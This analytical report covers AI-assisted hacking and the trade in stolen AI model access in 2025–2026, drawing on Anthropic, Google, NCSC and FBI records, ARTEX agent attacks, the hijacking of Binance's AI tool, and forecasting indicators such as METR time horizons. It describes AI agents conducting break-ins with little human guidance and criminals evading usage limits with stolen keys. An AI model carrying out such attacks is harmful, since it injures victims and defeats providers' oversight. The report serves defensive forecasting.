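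The scale of a hacking operation was never perfect evidence that a group was behind it. In 2019 Paige Thompson, a former Amazon engineer working alone, took data from more than 30 organizations, including the bank Capital One. Her case was unusual, and an investigator who assumed that 30 victims meant a gang would generally have been right. Anthropic now warns investigators that "sophistication has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation", and scale is no longer a reliable signal either.

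The number of things an operation does at once is also a weaker clue now to how many people are behind it. The Changsha operation ran five lines of work in parallel: break-ins, reconnaissance of foreign governments, searching for security flaws, malware and collection. Five years ago that would have suggested at least five people. Now a lead agent can split up a job, assign the parts to other agents and keep notes for the next session, so records that look like a department's may come from one person using AI agents.

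To judge how organized an operation was, investigators have to rely on traces of people dealing with one another, such as payments, arguments, job interviews, staff reports like Date Bait's and handovers like GTG-1002's. Without these traces, the level of organization is unknown, even for an attack on 40 companies in a weekend.

Investigators can also mistake a group for one person. Two friends who share tools and stolen logins could look like a single hacker to Anthropic, so describing a hacker as "lone" in a takedown report is also a judgment.

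The hacktivist is an odd case for escalation because the harm resembled that of an organized group, while the organization stayed at level 1. Neither progression nor adoption describes this combination. If many more people do the same, hacking could become much worse without any shift toward organized groups, and a record of the levels alone would not show it.

### The trade in stolen model access

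The hacktivist ran the campaign for a month entirely on other people's accounts. Companies that build on Claude or GPT identify themselves to the AI provider with an API key, a long password that software uses. Anyone who has the key can use the model, and the key's owner pays. Sysdig, a cloud security company, has tracked the theft of such access since May 2024 and calls it LLMjacking.

Hackers can resell a stolen key as well as use it for free computing, and the AI company sees their activity under the name of an innocent customer. Some ShinyHunters affiliates began running their attacks on a victim's own keys as soon as they found them, and used one key for about three weeks against other targets.

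In March 2026 an attacker took a key from a poorly protected server belonging to a researcher at METR, a group that tests AI models, and used about $600,000 of credit in three weeks (METR, 2026). Nobody noticed at first because METR's own tests use enormous amounts of computing and often produce odd errors. The developer had given METR the credits for free, so no bill arrived, and there was no way to cap spending on the key.

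Hijacked LLM access can leave paying customers with large bills. Google's security teams reported in November 2026 that some victims had incurred more than $100,000 in charges in a single day (Sugue, 2026, *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*). The victims were in North America, South America and the Asia-Pacific region, in industries from banking to transportation. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) reports that some lost $1 million before anyone cut off the access. It also describes Jet Night, a service that sells unlimited use for about $60 a month and that Google believes runs on stolen keys. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) covers the underground markets for these credentials.

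The trade in stolen keys has a division of labor. Thieves collect keys that developers left in public code, phone apps and websites, and brokers buy them. Resellers feed the keys into a service that switches to a new one whenever an old one stops working, and the final customer sees only a cheap subscription. Most of this activity is level 3, and some groups are at level 4. Storm-2139, the network Microsoft sued over sexual images, was an early example.

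Many customers are not criminals. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) attributes a market in unofficial access partly to researchers in places such as China, where AI companies don't offer their best models. Lenhard (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, tracked 49 of these services, known as relays. The cheapest charged 97.8% less than the official price. Lenhard, who has worked on preventing this kind of fraud, gives the example of a package that offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan. He calculates that each dollar spent buys 13 cents of usage, but this must be a slip, since 425 yuan is only about $60 and each dollar would buy roughly $55 of usage. Prices that low are hard to explain without stolen keys, abused free trials or some other fraud. The buyer could also be getting a cheaper model under a famous name.

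Anthropic found that GTG-50021, a group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers, sold what it claimed was discounted access to Claude but was really a different model. Its software also stole customers' Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers.

Criminals now steal access to AI models to use in attacks as well as to sell. Pogorelec (2026), in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*, reports that the security firm Bitsight found an autonomous hacking tool for sale on criminal forums that ran on stolen keys. A Russian-speaking criminal whom Anthropic calls GTG-50020 previously robbed hotel-booking and financial platforms, and once demanded between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for stolen data. The same hacker then broke into an AI vendor, took its keys, and attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days. The hacker was trying to reach a Claude model that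 Anthropic had not yet released, but every attempt failed.

In May 2026, hackers who made heavy use of AI agents similarly probed METR's systems, possibly looking for access to advanced models. METR does not identify them, and there is no public evidence that they were GTG-50020.

Stolen access lets a lone hacker use the same models as a funded group, without paying or giving a name. It also distorts takedown reports. A study of banned accounts will miss a hacker who uses a key stolen from a law firm, because Anthropic would ask the firm to replace the key and would have no reason to ban the firm.

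### Cases that Anthropic chose

Anthropic says that the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones, so the four cases can't be used to estimate how common each level is. Martin notes that the report gives no figures on how much misuse Anthropic finds overall. The study of 832 accounts comes closest to a total, but it doesn't record who was working with whom.

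The report improves on the GTG-1002 account in one respect, by including technical traces, such as the internet addresses the attackers used, so that other security teams can look for the same hackers in their own records. This partly addresses the criticism made in 2025, but the traces can show only that an attack took place, and only Anthropic can see how much of the work Claude did.

Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its two most capable lines of models, Fable and Mythos, and says Mythos's safeguards make harmful work much harder. That may be right, but hackers may also have preferred the cheaper models or gone undetected on the stronger ones. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to present alarming cases alongside reassurances about its safeguards, and its 2025 report ended by advising security teams to use AI for defense.

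Publishing these cases can hurt the company that does it. David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google, complained that some coverage would blame Claude without mentioning that Anthropic had found and stopped the attacks. He warned that if companies get nothing for sharing such cases, "they'll stop." The public record would then include fewer hacking operations, even if the actual number had not fallen.

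## AI-assisted attacks in the records of Google and governments

If AI-assisted attacks are increasing, people outside Anthropic should also see the increase, including the specialists who respond to break-ins, the police, and the regulators who collect breach reports.

Google's Threat Intelligence Group studies misuse of Google's Gemini models, much as Anthropic does with Claude. It also learns from Mandiant, the Google business that investigates break-ins at other companies, and from its own research into hackers' tools.

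### Google's changing vocabulary

Google has reported on hackers' use of AI five times since January 2025. According to Google Cloud's *AI risk and resilience*, the first report found state-sponsored groups trying out Gemini and similar models, mostly to work faster. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* followed in 2025, and Google published three more editions under the same title in February, May and September 2026.

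| Report | What Google presented as new | How it described the overall situation |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | State-sponsored groups experimenting with AI for coding, research and phishing | A productivity aid that brought largely no new abilities |
| November 2025 | Malware that uses AI to change its behavior while running | No longer only productivity gains; a "new operational phase" |
| February 2026 | Wider use in scouting, deception and writing malware | Productivity gains, "early indicators" and proofs of concept |
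| May 2026 | A previously unknown software flaw that criminals probably exploited with AI's help | A shift toward "industrial-scale" use |
| September 2026 | AI agents in live operations | "From Prompting to Autonomy" |

Google's wording did not become steadily more alarming. In November 2025 it announced that hackers had moved beyond productivity gains, but three months later it was describing productivity gains again. In May it said that PROMPTFLUX, a malware family from its earlier reports, was notable for its experimentation, although the November headline had suggested that the experiments were already over.

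The criminals in the May report were well-known groups planning a joint attack on many targets through a popular administration tool. Google alerted the tool's maker and may have stopped the attack before it began. Google doesn't think the criminals used Gemini, so it had no logs to check. It inferred that they had used AI from the attack script, which had a textbook layout, many explanatory notes and an invented severity score.

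Those traces are good evidence that a model wrote the script but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked for the code. Google is highly confident that AI helped with both, and argues that current models are good at spotting this kind of mistake in a program's logic.

Google had more direct evidence of AI use in PROMPTSPY, Android malware that uses Gemini to choose its actions on an infected phone. The security firm ESET had found the malware first. The malware's code contains the instructions to Gemini, so AI's role is certain, but Google mentions no victims in its account.

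The phrase "industrial-scale" fits some of Google's cases better than others. A North Korean group, APT45, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze known flaws and test ways of exploiting them. Other hackers automated the creation of AI accounts to get around usage limits. The phrase fits less well for a suspected Chinese group that used AI agents against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian security company, since Google described only those two targets.

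Elsewhere in the May report, Google said hackers mostly use AI as other people do, for research and troubleshooting. Propagandists had asked Gemini for articles and other material, but Google had not found any of it in circulation and saw no breakthrough in the propagandists' abilities.

Google's September report focused more on agents. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a shift among spies, criminals and influence operators that leaves defenders less time to respond. *Google warns cyber attackers are moving to agentic AI* (Mitchell, 2026) more cautiously describes advanced attackers as only "starting to incorporate" agents. That is hard to reconcile with the industrial-scale use reported in May, unless Google meant AI models in general then and self-directed agents in September.

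Google also found that prices for stolen AI credentials more than doubled on criminal marketplaces in 2026, according to The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*. Demand may be growing faster than supply, but better security could also raise prices by making credentials harder to steal.

Most of the named state-backed groups fit the pattern of established hackers adopting AI. APT45 and the Chinese-linked APT27 were both active long before ChatGPT. APT27 used Gemini to speed up work on software for managing a network that hides hackers' locations.

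### Britain's "marked rise"

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency, handles reports from victims and doesn't sell an AI model. On November 24, three of its officials wrote in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) that AI-assisted attacks had increased markedly since September. Organizations in several sectors were reporting attacks by "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets AI agents search a network for weaknesses and exploit them. Security testers built these frameworks to use on networks with the owners' consent.

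*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the effects ranged from outages to compromised systems. The officials thought attackers had become faster and more persistent at low cost, partly because they could use cheap open models or buy illegally resold access. They did not think the attacks were novel. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that they said the weaknesses were already known and the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything they had seen.

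The announcement seems to contradict what British officials had been saying for weeks. On September 22, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. The NCSC warned of an "unprecedented rise" in cyberattacks when it launched its annual review on November 3, but Martin (2026) noted in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had still not seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws being discovered.

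The dates explain part of the difference. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) is part of a review covering the year to August 31, just before the rise began. Victims also take time to discover a break-in and report it, so attacks from September might not have formed a pattern until November.

The statements also concern different quantities. If hackers switched from older tools to AI agents, the number of AI-assisted attacks would rise but the total would not. The NCSC's statement could therefore be true even if hacking in general has not increased. Neither Martin nor Johnson gives a figure for the size of the change.

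The NCSC infers AI's involvement from behavior on victims' networks. The frameworks generate a lot of conspicuous traffic, which makes them fairly easy to detect. This is a reasonable way to recognize a known tool, but it mostly catches the clumsiest attackers. The NCSC warned that future frameworks might be stealthier. If they are, the number of recorded attacks could fall even as the real number rises.

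### ARTEX and the FBI

The framework attracting the most attention in Britain was ARTEX, which was also the subject of an FBI alert on November 13. Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reproduces the alert, which gives an unusually full history of a hacking tool:

- In July 2026 a developer using the name Autumn-27 released ARTEX free on GitHub for authorized security testing.
- By August at least, a variety of hackers were using it against organizations around the world.
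- On October 8, after reports of abuse, the developer took it down. Copies and a commercial version, ARTEX PRO, stayed in circulation.
- By early November, researchers could see more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels on the open internet.

ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026), citing The Hacker News, reports a later count of 8,427 control panels between June 1 and November 24, of which 7,596 (90%) first appeared after the developer's takedown. This larger total probably includes every panel seen over almost six months, whereas the FBI's number is for a single moment. Some panels belong to researchers and legitimate testers, so neither number is a count of attackers.

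The FBI linked ARTEX to attacks on South Korean financial institutions that exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. In another case, attackers compromised a supplier, ConnectWise Cloud Backup, and tried to sign in to the systems of more than 2,250 of its customers. Attackers also targeted the European Commission in October, reportedly using ARTEX.

ARTEX has no AI model of its own and can work with models from many companies. The FBI found that attackers mostly ran it on Chinese models, particularly DeepSeek's, because they were capable and cheap. OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore usually not see these attacks, so the FBI's records usefully supplement takedown reports. The investigators also examined ARTEX installations that attackers controlled, which are much better evidence of AI use than fast traffic on a victim's network.

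On December 5 the FBI extended its warning from ARTEX to AI attack tools in general. Its *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) describes campaigns since at least October against several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide, including government and law enforcement. The November alert had dated ARTEX attacks to August, so October is probably when the newly described activity began, not when AI-driven hacking did.

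The FBI based the December notice on its own investigations and on reports from others. It listed signs that distinguish ARTEX from similar tools, such as the tool's name appearing in a victim's records. More general signs, such as quick decisions and rapid changes to failed requests, are less conclusive because ordinary automated scripts are also fast. Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, counted 102 internet addresses in the notice, but the FBI cautioned that an address attackers once used may now belong to somebody harmless.

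Skinner (2026) reports in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI did not name the targeted agencies or the attackers, and announced no arrests. Earlier that week, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said it had responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools. That supports the FBI's account, but "numerous" could mean a dozen or several hundred.

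The notice came weeks after widespread technology outages in the United States, which made it easy to connect the two. Officials attributed most of the outages to technical faults, although the Agriculture Department reported a security incident. Johnson adds that a rush to fix flaws found by AI may have caused some of the disruption. An outage therefore doesn't count as an AI attack without further evidence.

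Skinner also explains that the FBI now writes "super intelligence" for artificial intelligence, as in this notice, because of a Trump administration executive order. Anyone searching government records only for "AI" could miss some of these warnings and wrongly conclude that they had declined.

American officials had made stronger claims before the autumn, with less public evidence. In August, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) reported that federal agencies called a campaign against Siemens industrial controllers, which run pumps and other machinery, an "active threat". The unidentified hackers were still at the preparation stage, looking for exposed controllers and developing tools with AI.

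In September, FBI official Jason Bilnoski told CyberScoop and a security conference that the bureau saw an "exponential increase" in AI use by states and criminals. The article cites the AI section of the FBI's annual crime report as evidence of the effect, but that section mostly measures losses from investment fraud, so its figures can't be used to judge the effect on break-ins.

### Japan's breach reports

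Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October 2026, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily rate rose from fewer than seven reports to about 52.

This series is in one respect the best available, because it covers breaches of every kind. The regulator would have received these reports even if nobody had heard of ARTEX, so a new tendency to label attacks as AI-assisted could not have caused the jump by itself.

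But the evidence that AI played a part in it is weak. Observers think many of the breaches involved AI, but that is much weaker evidence than investigators finding traces of an agent in each one. A single compromised supplier can also lead to many reports if each of its customers files separately. In the ConnectWise case, one compromise put more than 2,250 customers at risk, and a supplier with a few hundred Japanese clients could account for a large part of the 830. Sixteen days is also a short period, and it may have coincided with the peak of a single wave.

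### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed a North Korean hacking group it calls TraderTraitor. The theft was seven times the total AI-related losses that Americans reported to the FBI in 2025. Counting it as AI crime would greatly increase the total, so it matters how much AI contributed to the theft.

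According to Futurism, Binance's investigation found that the hackers had prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the tool was one of Binance's own and that the other steps needed no AI. In his view, the attack was new because the victim had AI.

AI involvement is better established here than in Japan because the company that lost the money reported it. The theft counts as a misuse incident, since people deliberately turned an AI system against its owner. But it is a poor example of AI uplift, because the AI didn't necessarily make the hackers faster or more capable. Even before chatbots, one would expect a professional team to spend months preparing and to use fake interviews.

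The group is level 4 and was already stealing this way. In February 2025 the FBI blamed TraderTraitor for taking about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit. The Binance theft is therefore a case of an established group adopting AI, or perhaps finding that its victim had adopted it.

### Can AI run an attack from start to finish?

In January 2024 the NCSC expected AI to increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the following two years. In May 2025 it judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027 and that skilled people would have to stay involved. But it expected AI tools to bring more attacks on systems that lacked the latest security fixes, which is close to what it reported in November 2026.

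Later in 2025, Axios surveyed cases of ransomware gangs using AI and found that all of them still needed a human operator, "for now". Even GTG-1002, the Chinese operation that Anthropic exposed that November, needed people to approve the important steps.

A year later, human involvement had fallen. Eric Loui of the security firm CrowdStrike described an attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina in which the hacker chose the target, asked a model to find a way in, and gave no further guidance. Within 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a weakness. Loui said CrowdStrike was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. The FBI reported that some ARTEX attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target.

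ThreatRoundup reports that people still pick the targets and supervise the attacks. But the FBI believes ARTEX lets people with minimal technical skill run complex attacks, so the NCSC's 2025 forecast that skilled people would have to stay involved now looks wrong. The rest of that forecast still stands because it is limited to "advanced" attacks, and the autumn attacks mostly exploited known weaknesses.

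Laboratory results have already gone further. On December 1 the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models solved the hardest simulated network built by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The testers had not planted a flaw for the models to find.

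Although the test was not a misuse incident, it shows that the lack of a publicly documented, fully automated advanced attack is not reliable evidence that AI can't carry one out.

The NCSC and the FBI also seem to disagree about who benefits from AI tools. The NCSC sees no new capability for a typical attacker, while the FBI sees beginners doing what used to require expertise. Both can be right if the typical attacker was already competent, so that the tools save professionals time and bring amateurs closer to their level. This matters for escalation because amateurs who can hack alone add to level 1.

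### What the outside records confirm

Attacks in which AI agents do much of the work are now reaching real victims, and people outside the AI companies can see them. The best evidence is the FBI's examination of attackers' ARTEX installations, which doesn't depend on an AI company's claims or on guesses based on a script's style. The examination doesn't test Anthropic's estimate of how much of the work Claude did in GTG-1002.

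Outside evidence of a rise begins much later than Anthropic's. Anthropic's study of banned accounts found a growing share of riskier users by March 2026, but the rise in British records dates from September and the FBI's first ARTEX cases from August. Anthropic may have seen the change early, since a company can read a hacker's prompts months before a victim notices the attack. The later government records can't confirm this, because the attacks they describe mostly ran on other companies' models.

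The official warnings are also not fully independent of one another. Britain and the United States share intelligence, and in June their Five Eyes alliance, which also includes Australia, Canada and New Zealand, had jointly warned that AI would transform hacking within months. Once agencies publish the signs of a tool, more victims recognize it, so reports of ARTEX would probably have risen after the November 13 alert even if its use had stayed the same. The British rise started before that alert, so better recognition is less likely to explain it.

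Hardly any of these records include how organized the attackers were. According to Martin, the FBI says that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use ARTEX, a free tool, so its use in an attack doesn't show which kind of attacker was responsible. Johnson reports that hackers also increasingly build new software for each attack, which makes it harder for analysts to recognize a group by its tools, so one group could be mistaken for many.

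State-backed groups were prominent before the autumn. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said the agency had managed more than 200 incidents affecting Britain's critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and that about 75% seemed to have links to states, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. If the share stays near 75% as AI-assisted attacks increase, established groups are probably adopting AI tools about as quickly as other attackers. A falling share would suggest that newcomers are arriving faster.

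ARTEX spread more like Grok's undressing feature than like a criminal enterprise. Someone released an easy-to-use tool, strangers began abusing it within weeks, and removing the original did little to stop them because copies were already circulating. That history fits both general growth and adoption, but not progression, since none of the known attackers started out as a prankster with an AI tool.

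## Leading indicators for forecasters

A leading indicator is a measurable quantity that tends to change before the harm it helps forecast. Someone watching GitHub for new attack tools would have seen ARTEX about four months before the FBI's alert. They would also have seen many security tools that criminals ignored, so a new tool justifies a closer look but isn't enough to forecast harm.

### Four tests and eight indicators

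A useful indicator changes before the harm does and is published regularly. It has a baseline, an earlier value measured by the same people in the same way. It doesn't rise just because people put more effort into finding or reporting misuse.

Laboratory measurements are the least affected by changes in reporting effort, because hiring more fraud investigators can't change how well a model hacks a test network. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed models at hacking. METR, a model-testing group, measures the length of software tasks that models can complete. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) contains its latest figures. Crime records are closer to the harm but arrive later.

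In the table, "effort" means that extra reporting effort would not inflate the number much.

| Indicator | Source | Latest value | Direction | Tests it passes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models' lag in hacking ability | AISI | 4 to 7 months in July 2026 | Down from 6 to 10 months, then roughly steady | Early, baseline, effort | Measures what criminals could use, not what they do use |
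| Length of software task a model completes half the time | METR | Up to 27 hours in November 2026 | Up, doubling about every 3.6 months | Early, baseline, effort | Irregular updates and few very long tasks |
| Price of stolen AI credentials | Google | More than doubled during 2026 | Up | Early, effort | Both higher demand and better security raise prices |
| Share of banned hacking accounts with medium or higher risk scores | Anthropic | 56% in the half-year to March 2026 | Up from 33% | Early, baseline | A single study, and better detection raises the share |
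| AI-related losses in complaints | FBI | $893 million in 2025 | No earlier figure | Regular | Depends on victims mentioning AI |
| Highest Breakout Scale rating | OpenAI | Category 5 in October 2026 | Up from 2 in 2024 | Baseline | OpenAI picks the cases and rates them |
| Reports of breaches by unauthorized access | Japan's privacy regulator | 830 in 16 days of October 2026 | Up from under 200 a month in spring | Baseline, effort | One breached supplier can produce hundreds |
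| Share of new database entries about events from the same quarter | AI Incident Database | 38% for May to July 2026 | No earlier figure | Regular | Changes with the editors' searches |

None of the eight indicators passes all four tests. The early ones are mostly about tools, and the ones about victims come late. The last row is a control that helps a forecaster judge whether a rise in the incident count comes from slow filing.

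### What criminals can download

The gap between open and closed models matters because a company can ban a user of its closed model, but the developer of an open model cannot recall downloaded copies or stop users from removing the safeguards.

AISI's range of four to seven months comes from two kinds of test. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, matched a closed model from February on short hacking tasks. On longer exercises, in which a model must work through a simulated network, it matched one from November 2025. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index of hacking ability, got a similar result when Barry compared the newer GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

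On December 8, AISI published a third measurement of the gap between open and closed models. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares a Chinese model whose weights were released in November with a closed Anthropic model from June, a gap of five months. The gap has hardly changed since the summer, so open models are still improving as fast as closed ones.

Open-weight models trail the leading models by a steady four to seven months, which allows a rough forecast. On December 1, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that they succeeded in every completed run, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol, the model involved in the Hugging Face breach, never succeeded. Counting from the announcement, an open-weight model could do the same between April and July 2027.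 It might happen sooner, since the two models existed before the announcement.

That forecast is about ability, but criminals also need a reason to use it. The NCSC found that good security practice would have stopped nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it saw in the autumn, so most attackers did not need a model that can breach a well-defended network.

The price of stolen access is harder to interpret than the gap. Lenhard's list of 49 relays, the services that resell access to AI models, would be a decent indicator if someone checked the same 49 every month and recorded their prices and how many were still running. If prices rise while relays disappear, security is probably improving, but if the number of relays rises too, demand is the more likely cause.

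### METR's time horizons

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, that the model has an even chance of completing. To estimate it, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group pays skilled professionals to do each task, has the model attempt it six times, and fits a curve to the results. Written out, the curve is

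p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the model's horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. If β were 1, the model would have a one in four chance at a task three times as long as its horizon.

A 27-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish them several times faster. METR's tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Unlike most jobs, they are self-contained and have clear success criteria, so a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can replace an employee for three days.

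Horizons grow about tenfold in a year at the pace that Kinniment and colleagues report. AISI estimates a separate horizon for hacking tasks, at 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. Three months later it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, and two models released in the spring exceeded that faster trend.

Outsiders who have reanalyzed METR's data trust its estimate of how fast time horizons are growing more than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in how long people took to complete each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts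 raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. A model's time horizon can therefore grow from three minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases, so comparing the speed of early and recent progress can mislead.

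Even well-informed forecasters have trouble with this series. On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. Seven weeks later a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative. The 12-hour estimate had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its existing tasks. The 27 hours in November would fall inside Cotra's January range, but Kinniment and colleagues measured it on new and harder tasks, so we can't tell from it whether the forecast or the retraction was closer.

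For misuse, time horizons are mainly useful for forecasting hacking. The scammers behind Date Bait used ChatGPT to translate messages and write daily reports, tasks that take a person minutes. The image generators used to make fake nudes of classmates didn't need the ability to carry out long tasks. If METR's time-horizon estimate doubles twice more by the summer, that would be a reason to expect longer unattended break-ins, but hardly any reason to expect more romance scams.

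### Watching what attackers do

Anthropic's figure for risky accounts is based on actual misuse of its model, so it is a more direct measure than any laboratory score. It would be far more useful if the company repeated the study and, each time, rescored a fixed sample of old accounts under the current rules. Any rise in those accounts' scores would come from a change in the scoring rather than in users' behavior.

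The number of victims per operator is hard to use as a measure of what AI adds. A handful of famous cases, such as those of the French-speaking hacktivist and Paige Thompson, does not establish a trend, and the measure requires knowing how many people were involved, which is the fact investigators most often lack.

Attackers may increasingly use several companies' models at once. No one publishes a count of these attackers, since each company sees only the activity on its own models. Matching them is possible, since OpenAI has already recognized one of its banned actors in a case that Anthropic exposed. If companies compared their lists and published the number of actors that two or more of them had banned, no single company could inflate that indicator by reporting more.

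Forecasters who use takedown reports also need to control for growth in the reports themselves, both in the number of cases and in the length of each write-up. A ten-page account of a scam will usually mention departments, supervisors and pay, which a single paragraph may leave out. As companies write more about each case, more cases will appear to involve standing groups. Forecasters can partly correct for this by comparing write-ups of similar length.

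### Borrowing from disease surveillance

Simon Mylius, a researcher affiliated with MIT FutureTech, and colleagues want to track AI incidents the way epidemiologists track flu, by making estimates from incomplete data. Health agencies have never had complete data. Laboratories send flu results late, the number of people tested changes, and a frightening news story sends more people to the doctor, but epidemiologists still estimate the outbreak. Mylius co-wrote both papers that develop the idea for AI.

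The first step is to correct for reporting delay by estimating what has already happened from records that are still coming in, which epidemiologists call nowcasting. The AI Incident Database's summer batch contained 56 events from May to July 2026. If editors had filed only half of the events in earlier quarters by the time each quarter ended, the nowcast for May to July would be about 112.

Abraham and colleagues found that half of deepfake incidents since 2021 had a reporting delay of a day or less. This delay seems to run from the event to the news story. Editors often take much longer to file the case, so a forecaster who corrected only for the reporting delay would still undercount incidents in recent months.

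In their deepfake study, Abraham and colleagues adjusted for use and publicity, then sorted each month into one of six phases. The first four are no recorded cases, rare cases, rapid growth, and an endemic stage in which the harm persists at a high level. In the last two, controls are working, and the harm is first common but contained, then rare.

They also checked the phases from the AI Incident Database against California's collision reports for self-driving cars. The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. The usual measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, is the improvement over chance divided by the largest possible improvement:

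(15.3 − 9.7) / (100 − 9.7) = 0.062

A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement, so 0.062 is close to useless. Reading the entries closely worked better. The researchers identified the start of Waymo's testing and the arrival and departure of its rival Cruise, and these lined up with important changes in risk. But they had already analyzed the collision data, so a fair test would use a panel that had not.

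No outside record exists for deepfakes. Abraham and colleagues' method put the turning point at March 2022, a year before the raw count took off, and the adjusted risk stayed high for the remaining 43 months of data. They connect the date with two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion, but both appeared in 2023. A better match is the fake video of President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to surrender, which spread in March 2022. The labels also depend on judgment. The full six-phase scheme put deepfakes in the "endemic and mitigated" phase, but the researchers chose "unmitigated" because they knew of no intervention that had worked at a structural level.

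In one comparison of interventions, TikTok's 2020 policy on deepfakes was followed by a clear fall in the adjusted risk, while the EU's AI Act and an international declaration on AI safety had no effect or seemed to make things worse. This fits the Grok case, where a change by one company cut the number of images within days. The comparison is weak evidence about laws, though, because incidents can rise after a law passes for unrelated reasons.

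The companion paper, by Mengesha and colleagues, is more immediately useful to forecasters because it defines harms in a way that can be counted. Their template specifies a subject, an opportunity for harm, a risk event and a timeframe, so a question takes the form "Among these people who do this, how many suffer that per year?" They call a harm "escalating" if both use and harm per use are growing, and "mitigating" if use grows but harm per use falls. Their estimates for chatbots and suicide would count as mitigating, even though the number of bad responses rose. Where nobody can estimate use to within a factor of 100, they give no answer.

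They use "escalating" to mean increasing in frequency, so a harm that lone teenagers cause more and more often would qualify. A forecaster interested in organization has to include the level of organization in the definition of the risk event, for example by counting only frauds for which police have named at least two people with different roles.

### One rise in takedown cases, with numbers

Suppose an AI company reports twice as many hacking cases this year as last, and a forecaster wants to know whether AI-assisted hacking grew by at least half. Before seeing the report, the forecaster gave that a 30% chance. The forecaster also thinks there is a 60% chance that the company expanded its investigations team, regardless of how much hacking grew. The invented figures below are the chances that the company's cases would double in each situation.

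| | Hacking really grew | It did not |
|---|---|---|
| Company expanded its team | 95% | 80% |
| Company did not | 70% | 10% |

Weighting the two rows by 60% and 40% gives an 85% chance that cases double if hacking grew and a 52% chance if it didn't. Out of 1,000 imaginary years, hacking grows in 300, and cases double in 255 of those. It doesn't grow in the other 700, and cases double in 364 of those. Hacking therefore grew in 255 of the 619 years when cases doubled, so seeing a doubling only raises the forecaster's estimate that hacking grew from 30% to 41%.

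If the company announces that it expanded its team, only the top row applies and the estimate is 34%. If the forecaster had first thought an expansion only 10% likely, the same doubling would have raised the estimate to 65%.

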